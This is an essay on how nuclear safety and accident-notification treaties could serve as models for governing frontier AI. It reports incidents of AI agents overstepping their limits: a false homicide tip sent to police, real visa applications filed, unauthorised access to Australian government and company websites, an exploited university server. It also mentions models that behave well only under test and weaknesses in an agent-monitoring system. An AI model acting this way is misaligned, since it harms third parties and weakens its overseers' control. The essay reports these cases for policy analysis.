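The nuclear negotiators could use safety principles the IAEA had already published, and engineers in rival countries agreed on what makes fuel melt. AI has no test that experts accept as proof of alignment, partly because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. METR and Anthropic disagreed about what Anthropic's reports had established, even though they had access to the same evidence.

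The EU has had trouble producing technical standards even for its rules on high-risk AI, which covers areas such as hiring. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, and companies and member states complained. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Standards for alignment would probably take longer, because researchers are still working out what to measure.

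The nuclear convention requires safety assessments, not a test that certifies a reactor as safe. Article 19 also requires operators to set "safe boundaries for operation" based on analysis, tests and experience. An AI convention could do the same. A developer with little evidence about a new agent might have to run it on computers with no internet connection, and could loosen the limits as evidence accumulated. Such limits reduce the harm the agent can do, whether or not it is aligned. They also make it less useful, so companies would press to loosen them early. To judge whether that was safe, the regulator would need evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

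### Two governments and few qualified reviewers

The Center for American Progress lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading AI developers, followed by other American companies and by DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most frontier developers, which makes negotiation simpler than it was for nuclear power.

Peer review would be harder under an AI convention than under the nuclear one. In the nuclear reviews, Japan's regulator can expect questions from people who inspect similar reactors in France or the United States. For frontier AI, the officials best qualified to question American regulators might be Chinese, and vice versa.

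Hatz describes Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing complex technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Checking how a company supervises its most advanced models looks similarly complex.

Other countries can build expertise, as Britain has done through AISI. The EU can also demand access to American models as a condition of selling them in Europe. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, foreign reviewers may have to judge American supervision mainly from documents.

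### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much even a friendly review may have to leave out. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the removed evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. Article 11 of the nuclear convention addresses a similar concern by requiring adequate money for safety throughout a plant's life.

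Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason deserves more weight than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a developer that explains how it speeds up its research may help others move faster with less care. A power company does not face this problem when it publishes its flood study, which does not help a competitor build a more dangerous reactor.

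The nuclear convention lets a state mark information as confidential and requires the other parties to use it only for the review. The same rule would give less protection in AI, because an official who has read about a better training method will still know it when reporting to their own government.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a partial solution. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and it published a table describing what it could not discuss. A convention could let a small group of reviewers see everything and publish their conclusions with a similar table. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers. METR acknowledges that companies might deny it access in future if it criticises redactions, so the reviewers would need a legal right of entry that no developer could withdraw.

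### Reports that go out of date

METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

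If the trend held, a horizon of 27 hours would double ten times during a three-year review cycle, reaching about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. The trend may well not hold that long, and the horizon measures skill, not danger. Still, a report on the AI models of 2026 would be mostly out of date by 2029, whereas a reactor changes very little in three years.

Meeting more often would not be enough, because AI models' time horizons would still grow tenfold between yearly meetings. In the latest nuclear cycle, reports were also due more than seven months before the meeting. At METR's rate, the horizon would double twice in that time, so by the time delegates discussed a model, its successors could have four times its horizon.

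Tying reports to models would be better than tying them to the calendar. A government could be required to file a short update before a developer first used any model with at least twice the time horizon of the last one reported. At the current pace, there would be about 17 updates a year from five developers' models, which a small permanent staff could read. The full meetings could then focus on the regulators, which change more slowly than models do. The nuclear convention already allows something similar, because it sets a maximum interval between meetings but no minimum, and a majority of parties can call an extraordinary meeting.

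### The same model in an office and an army

The nuclear convention leaves out military reactors, which are fairly easy to separate from civil power plants because a submarine's reactor, for example, is a different machine in a different place. But an AI developer can copy a civil model onto a classified military network with few changes. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress.

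If an AI convention excluded everything military, it would leave out these copies, models trained for armed forces, intelligence agencies' hacking agents, and autonomous weapons. Some of these systems' failures would affect civilians abroad. An agent meant to spread through an enemy's networks might also disable a hospital in a neutral country. A developer might move risky work into a defence contract to avoid inspection.

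A narrower exclusion could exempt missions and classified data but not the underlying model. The developer would have to assess the model before anyone, including an army, used it. The government could tell other governments that a military version existed without describing it. The convention would still not cover models built entirely inside a defence ministry. Even these limited requirements would meet resistance, since the Defense Department's feud with Anthropic began when the company tried to insist on safeguards for military use.

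### A first national report

Suppose the United States joined an AI safety convention and had to submit its first report in 2027. The report might have these chapters:

| Chapter | Contents |
|---|---|
| Developers and models | Each company covered and its most capable models, including unreleased ones |
| Law and regulator | Who can approve or stop a model, under which law, and how many staff can test one |
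| Assessments | Each developer's risk report, the outside review and any disagreement between them |
| Operation | What internal agents may do, who monitors them, and the result of the last shutdown drill |
| Lessons learned | What developers and regulators changed after incidents such as the July attack by Mythos 5 |
| Information withheld | The subjects left out, with a reason for each |

Much of the first chapter would be new to other governments, and perhaps to parts of the US government. The chapter on law would be awkward to write because it would have to explain how a voluntary framework came to determine when companies could release their models.

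Having read the report, the other parties might ask:

1. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Does the regulator agree, and did it see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report?
2. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until July 2026 to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems. Who outside the company has checked?
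3. By what written standard did the government withdraw Anthropic's models on 12 June and allow them back on 1 July, and would it apply the same standard to a competitor?

The second question is the easiest to answer usefully. METR had not verified the repairs when Bot Mutiny reported on them, so if nobody else had either, the regulator could send someone to check them before the next meeting. An honest answer to the first would show whether the regulator relies on the companies for its information. The government would probably refuse to answer the third on national security grounds. The other parties would learn something about the regulator's independence from the refusal, but they could not make the government change its answer.

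### Whether to start with a weak convention

A convention that required only reports and "appropriate steps" would have the best chance of attracting both the United States and China. It would at least bring regulators together and make each government write down who supervises its AI developers. The parties to the nuclear convention tightened their procedures over time, for example by publishing most national reports.

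But they have never strengthened the treaty's text, even after Fukushima. AI also leaves less time for gradual improvement. The nuclear convention entered into force 28 months after its adoption, and the first review meeting could be held up to 30 months after that. At METR's rate, there would be 16 doublings in those 58 months.

Deadlines in the treaty would help only if governments kept to them. The EU had a fixed date for its high-risk AI rules, but on 29 June 2026, five weeks before that date, its member states gave final approval to postponing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

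The nuclear record suggests that an AI safety convention should start with weak terms only where they will be easy to strengthen. Technical requirements can begin as loose guidance if a two-thirds majority can later tighten them for every party without a new round of ratification. The treaty should include from the start the reviewers' right to see unredacted evidence, the publication of reports and the duty to report on each new model, because governments that dislike these terms will have a say in any later amendment.

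These are also the terms that the American government, which keeps its own testing framework secret, seems least likely to accept. If it refuses, Britain, Japan and the EU countries could begin by reviewing one another's supervision without a treaty, and use the EU's legal powers to learn what they can about American models. They would learn less about the most advanced models than they might under a convention that included the United States and China. But they could change their rules whenever they learned something, without asking the two governments that have most to lose from stricter ones.

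## How accidents are notified, in nuclear law and for AI

A country that has joined the Early Notification Convention must warn others about a nuclear accident that might affect them, even before it has hurt anyone. Most legal duties to report AI incidents apply only after serious harm, and the report goes to a domestic authority. These duties are poorly suited to AI agents, because agents can act on computers in another country within seconds and their developers may not notice for weeks.

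### From the Chernobyl explosion to a treaty

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The next afternoon the authorities evacuated nearly 50,000 people from the neighbouring town of Pripyat, but they did not tell any other country about the accident.

On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The staff first suspected their own reactors but found no leak. The wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union, so Swedish diplomats asked Moscow what had happened. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, they admitted in a statement of a few sentences on Moscow television that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

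On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system of prompt warning. That summer, government experts in Vienna drafted the treaties on notification and assistance in about four weeks. States adopted both on 26 September, and the notification treaty took effect on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion.

The disaster was only one reason the notification treaty came so quickly. Negotiators could work from the non-binding guidelines of 1984 and 1985, and the treaty needed only three states to take effect. It also required little of governments, which had to promise to notify other countries after an accident but not to rebuild their reactors. The treaty on plant safety, which required more, took eight years.

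Chernobyl probably made states willing to sign, while the existing drafts and the light burden on states explain much of why they agreed so quickly. We cannot separate these causes from one case. Still, anyone who wants a notification treaty for AI would do well to have a draft ready before a disaster and to keep it separate from more burdensome demands.

### What obliges a country to give notice

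The notification trigger is in Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. It must also meet three conditions:

1. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
2. The release has crossed a border or may cross one.
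3. It could matter for radiological safety in another state.

Because of the words "likely", "may" and "could", a government can be required to warn its neighbour before any radioactivity escapes. Suppose a plant 30 kilometres from the border loses its cooling while its containment building is still intact. The government already has to give the warning if the operator expects the fuel to melt within hours and cannot be sure the building will hold.

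Fukushima illustrates why the duty to notify should not depend on proven harm. Much of the radioactivity blew out over the Pacific, and people in other countries received doses far below those from natural background radiation. A government could argue in hindsight that the release never mattered for safety abroad, but nobody could have known that on the first day, when Japan began sending information to the IAEA.

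The country where the accident happens judges whether the conditions are met. The treaty sets no radiation dose above which a release counts as significant, and no deadline in hours. A government must notify other countries "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. If another country believes it failed to do so, the two must first negotiate. After a year, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of this when it joined. This process is too slow to help people who need to decide whether to stay indoors during an accident.

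After the first warning, the government must promptly send any information it has that would help others limit the harm. Article 5 lists the likely cause, the amount and make-up of the release, how the release is expected to develop, radiation measurements, protective measures, and the weather forecast, which neighbours need to predict where the cloud will go. The government only has to send the data it has at the time and update them as the emergency develops, so it cannot use an unfinished investigation as a reason to wait. Every party also keeps a contact point open around the clock.

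Article 3 lets states choose whether to report accidents outside the list, including those involving nuclear weapons, by providing that they "may notify". The five nuclear-weapon states have declared that they intend to report weapons accidents anyway, but no other country can hold them to this under the treaty.

The convention might not have made the Soviet government speak much sooner. The government would clearly have had a duty to notify other countries by the time it evacuated Pripyat, but the treaty has no penalty for silence, and the government was also keeping the news from most of its own citizens. The Swedes would at least have had a named office in Moscow to call, and that office would have been legally required to answer promptly, as far as it reasonably could.

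### Asking other countries for help

Under the companion treaty, the Assistance Convention, a country facing a nuclear or radiological emergency can ask any other party or the IAEA for help, wherever the accident began. A country that is asked must quickly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The requesting country normally directs the work on its territory. It also gives the visiting experts legal immunity for what they do there, because few would come if they could be taken to court in a foreign country for a mistake.

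Brazil asked for help under the convention in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine and people handled the glowing caesium inside. Four people died. The accident involved no reactor and little radioactivity left the area, so Brazil mainly needed assistance rather than a way to warn neighbouring countries.

An AI agreement on assistance would have to involve companies more directly. If an agent were spreading through a small country's hospital computers, other governments could send security experts, but only the developer might be able to identify the model, read its logs and shut off its access. The developer's government would therefore need the power to make the company help. It is reasonable to give visiting experts immunity, but the company whose agent caused the emergency should not get immunity in exchange for helping.

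### Smaller events and the seven-level scale

Most mishaps at nuclear plants pose no danger to other countries. Since 1990, governments have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event is. The scale runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with level 0 for events of no safety significance. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, Three Mile Island 5, and the Tokaimura fuel plant accident 4. The ratings reflect harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and how many layers of protection failed, so an event can be rated even if no radioactivity escaped.

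Each level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to represent an event about ten times as severe as the level below. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 six days later, and raised it to 7 a month after the earthquake. By that measure, the first rating understated the accident's severity by a factor of about a thousand. A rule requiring countries to warn others only above a certain severity would have depended on that first estimate, so it is good that INES ratings do not trigger the Early Notification Convention.

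Countries share technical lessons through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Participating countries choose which events to report and explain what went wrong, and the reports go mainly to regulators and operators. The system covers faults such as a stuck valve, even when they don't lead to a core meltdown.

The AI Incident Database is a public counterpart for AI, and it also accepts alleged harms. It relies heavily on news coverage, so if a model misbehaves inside a company and no journalist hears of it, the database will probably miss the event.

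### What AI laws require, and how soon

The main rules for reporting incidents with advanced AI models differ in how they define an incident and in the developer's deadline for reporting one.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | The legal duty since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
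| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, in a law modelled largely on California's | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. None of these laws requires anyone to warn a government elsewhere.

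In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and called this process "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement did not define an incident or name a penalty for failing to disclose one. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, so its legal force is uncertain.

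The task force soon put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and related work.

The written laws are much narrower than the White House's demand. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared the European and Californian rules as they stood in April 2026 and found that both mostly require harm to have already happened. In their reading, stolen model weights are a critical safety incident in California only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer that discovers the theft can't easily know whether it has, because the thief uses the weights on somebody else's computers,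 and by the time the harm is confirmed, the best chance to prevent it has passed.

They identify one Californian reporting trigger that does not depend on confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the statute excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

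The EU code goes further than the Act on this point, since its five-day deadline covers the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach. But the code binds only developers that choose to sign it.

### Eight questions for an AI incident

Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order.

| Criterion | Question |
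|---|---|
| Causation | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy its weights out, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together |
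| Harm | Is there a recognised kind of harm, and is it severe or catastrophic? |
| Spread | Does containing it require other countries? |
| Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that other systems or countries may share? |

The result is one of three decisions. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

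The criterion for immediate escalation resembles the nuclear trigger because neither requires proof of harm. It is modelled on a World Health Organization rule that countries must report every case of smallpox. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that incidents meeting the criterion leave little time to act, and that no single organisation can see the whole path from the first event to the harm.

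The researchers then tried the criteria on ten incidents, most of them well documented.

| Decision | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Spying by a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's coding tool; mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-aligned websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
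| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged poison plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting in Israel; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

These decisions look sensible, but the test was easy because the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. In the fake image and psychological harm cases, no single category of harm reached "severe" on their scale. Both cases escalated only because the researchers grouped many small events and used their own judgement, rather than the written scale, to rate the total as severe. That judgement is easy to defend, since Grok's users made about 6,700 fake images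 an hour at the peak.

The test also mostly covers misuse. In four of the five escalated cases, people used AI to cause harm deliberately. The coding agent that attacked the maintainer is the only clear example of a misaligned system, and it led to an alert. The results therefore show little about how well the criteria would work in an AI accident that called for international help.

Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria. They argue that an assessor can rarely determine it in the first hours, and that countries report a disease outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. This is sound advice for a notification system, because a government whose power grid is failing needs to know at once that an AI agent is involved, and investigators can work out later whether somebody sent it. Notification could therefore serve both a misuse ban and an AI safety convention, even if the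 two treaties were otherwise separate.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives these details.

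The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this case and several others. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

A nuclear-style trigger for AI might require notice when three conditions are met: a system acts, or is likely to act, on outside computers without permission; the effects may cross a border; and they could matter for another country's safety. The tip arguably meets the first condition, since the site invites tips from the public but not invented ones. It fails the other two because an American company's model misled an American police force. The United States would therefore have had no duty to notify anyone, though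 it could have done so voluntarily.

The result depends partly on luck, because Anthropic's test used random web pages and the model could have landed on a police site in Toronto. The tip would then have crossed a border, although a message in a spam folder would hardly matter for Canada's safety. It would be better to ask whether the test as a whole was likely to cause harm abroad. A government that knew a company was letting agents act on random live websites might reasonably have required more supervision before the first complaint.

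California's SB 53 would not have required a report either. The tip injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. The model deceived the police rather than its developer, and it was not trying to escape Anthropic's controls. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Haiku may fall below that threshold because it is Anthropic's line of smaller models.

Even if the tip had counted, the deadline would have made little difference. The 15 days run from discovery, so Anthropic would have had until 13 October, and it published its report four days before that. It would have had no duty to report to California during the 72 days before it noticed the tip.

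**The escalation criteria.** The AI system caused the incident, and no exclusion applies. The incident did not lead to immediate escalation because Anthropic could have stopped the model at any time, though the company did not know it needed to.

The pattern criterion is more revealing. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes a report in which Anthropic describes models wrongly submitting forms on two public tests and in internal use. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and, over several months, filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

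Even together, these cases caused little harm, and other countries did not have to help contain them. But they do qualify as a near miss, because if the spam filter had passed the tip on, detectives might have spent days on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. Other companies' agents may well have the same fault. The criteria therefore point to an alert, as they did for the agent that attacked the software maintainer. Anthropic would have shared the failure with other developers and governments, without calling for an international response.

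An alert seems about right. The White House's rule is stricter because it requires immediate disclosure of any incident. If it had existed in September, Anthropic would probably have broken it by calling the police nine or ten days after the discovery. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. The nuclear treaty handles this better by separating a short first warning from the details that follow. Anthropic could have told the police on 28 September that one of its models had sent a false tip, and explained why later.

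### When the break-in happens in another country

In a cross-border case from June 2026, OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites without permission during internal training and testing. The sites included a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the models did not reach anyone's medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of this almost three months after it happened. The Soviet Union admitted to the Chernobyl accident in less than three days, though it was under pressure to explain radiation measured in Sweden.

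The incident meets at least two conditions of a nuclear-style trigger for notification, because the models acted on outside computers and those computers belonged to another country. It is debatable whether the incident mattered for Australia's safety, but a break-in at a government health agency would be a reasonable threshold.

A notification treaty alone might not have informed Australia any sooner. Under the nuclear model, the US government would have had the duty to warn Australia, but it might not have known about the break-in, because California's law did not require OpenAI to report one that injured nobody. The United States could therefore have complied fully with the treaty without telling Australia anything.

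So national reporting rules have to cover less serious incidents than the treaty does. A nuclear regulator usually hears about a failed pump long before it has to decide whether to notify neighbouring countries. An AI regulator would similarly need developers to report break-ins to it, and would then decide which foreign governments to tell.

A simpler rule would require the developer to tell the affected organisation directly, wherever it is, and copy in both governments. This would be faster and would not depend on relations between the two countries. OpenAI admits it should have done more to tell Australia promptly once it knew. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company offers to work with the Australian government on how developers and governments disclose such incidents.

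### Harm that no instrument can detect

The Swedish plant's own instruments detected the radiation, so it did not need to trust the Soviet government. AI incidents rarely give outsiders such clear evidence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records but did not know an AI system had written it until Anthropic told them. A hacked organisation may find traces of the intrusion in its logs and still not know whether they came from a criminal or a company's test.

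Developers could make outside detection easier by having their agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, much as search engine crawlers do. This would help with ordinary mistakes but much less with agents that get around restrictions, which are the ones people most need to detect.

Some AI harm has no moment of release. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed. If it does harm some of them, the harm is spread over many countries and continues every week. A rule that required notice of any harm abroad would then apply constantly, and the notices would provide no new information.

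Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose OpenAI had to notify governments only if the share of users with these signs rose to 0.10%. Its figures imply roughly 700 million weekly users, so that rise would mean about 200,000 more people with these signs.

This works only if companies measure the same thing. OpenAI counts signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic has studied how often conversations might weaken a person's own judgement. A developer that chooses its own measure also decides what level counts as normal. Slow harm of this kind seems better suited to a government's regular report to other countries than to an emergency warning system.

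### Near misses and too many reports

Gomez and colleagues point out that no binding AI framework requires developers to report near misses, although aviation and other industries have long treated them as useful warnings. The accident at Three Mile Island showed why such reports matter in the nuclear industry, because the plant's operators had never heard about a similar valve failure elsewhere.

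The difficulty is the number of near misses. Anthropic has its models attempt each test task hundreds or thousands of times. If a company ran a million agent tasks a week, and one in a thousand involved a small breach of the rules, it would have 1,000 near misses to report every week (both figures are invented). A regulator could not investigate them all and could easily miss an important one.

Grouping incidents by cause would reduce the number of reports. If 900 of the 1,000 happened because agents looked for the real website when a practice page failed to load, the developer could send one report with a count. EU rules already require banks to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. However, the developer usually decides what the cause was, and it may group a worrying case with many harmless ones.

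### Developers who notice late

All the deadlines in the European and American laws start when the developer learns of an incident or concludes that one has happened. A company that never checks what its AI agents did may have nothing to report, which gives companies an incentive not to check.

Before the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had focused its reviews on cybersecurity tests. It found the false tip after extending the reviews to other tasks with internet access. A company that looked less carefully would probably still not know about such an incident.

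The remedy is to require developers to look for accidents. For example, a regulator could require them to review the records of any agent with live internet access within a week. That review would have found the false tip by 25 July, provided that it recognised the tip as a problem. Automated tools would have to do most of the reviewing, and they miss some problems too. Anthropic's tool for blocking the behaviours in its report blocked every one of those cases. But the company built the tool with those behaviours in mind, so this is limited evidence that it would catch the next failure, which may look different.

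Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Confirming this before allowing access is safer, and a licence could require it from the start.

### Reports that help attackers

Unlike a warning about radiation, a warning about an AI agent may add to the danger by showing criminals how to repeat what the agent did. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on a university's server and used it to run commands there. Anyone who learned the university's name before the university fixed the flaw could have tried the same thing.

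Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request. Outsiders cannot easily check its claim that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police and the State Department confirmed their own cases, so the public has a second account of at least those two. The nuclear treaty lets a state send information in confidence, and California keeps incident reports out of its public records.

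Security researchers often handle this problem by telling the owner of a faulty system first and publishing later, commonly after 90 days. An AI rule could likewise require the developer to tell the affected organisation at once and the governments concerned within a day or two, in confidence. The developer would then publish the case when the owner had fixed the flaw or the deadline had passed. Without a fixed deadline, a company could use an unrepaired flaw as an excuse for keeping its own failure secret.

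### What happens to companies that report

Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the only ones who can see an AI incident at an early stage, and that they have the least reason to report it. Two cases from 2026 might lead a company to disclose incidents only when asked. Anthropic contacted the government about its cases, and the White House task force publicly accused it of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. Google's explanation was that the model had stopped each time.

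Aviation investigators deal with this problem by looking for causes without assigning blame. The White House may be moving in the same direction. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website.

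Such protection should be narrow. It should spare a company a fine for an incident it reports promptly, but it should not take away a victim's right to compensation or protect a company that knew about the fault and did nothing. Leniency also works only if a company that hides an incident risks being caught. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's centre for testing AI, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification. If an inspector could read a sample of a developer's records, the developer would have a reason to report an incident before the inspector found it.
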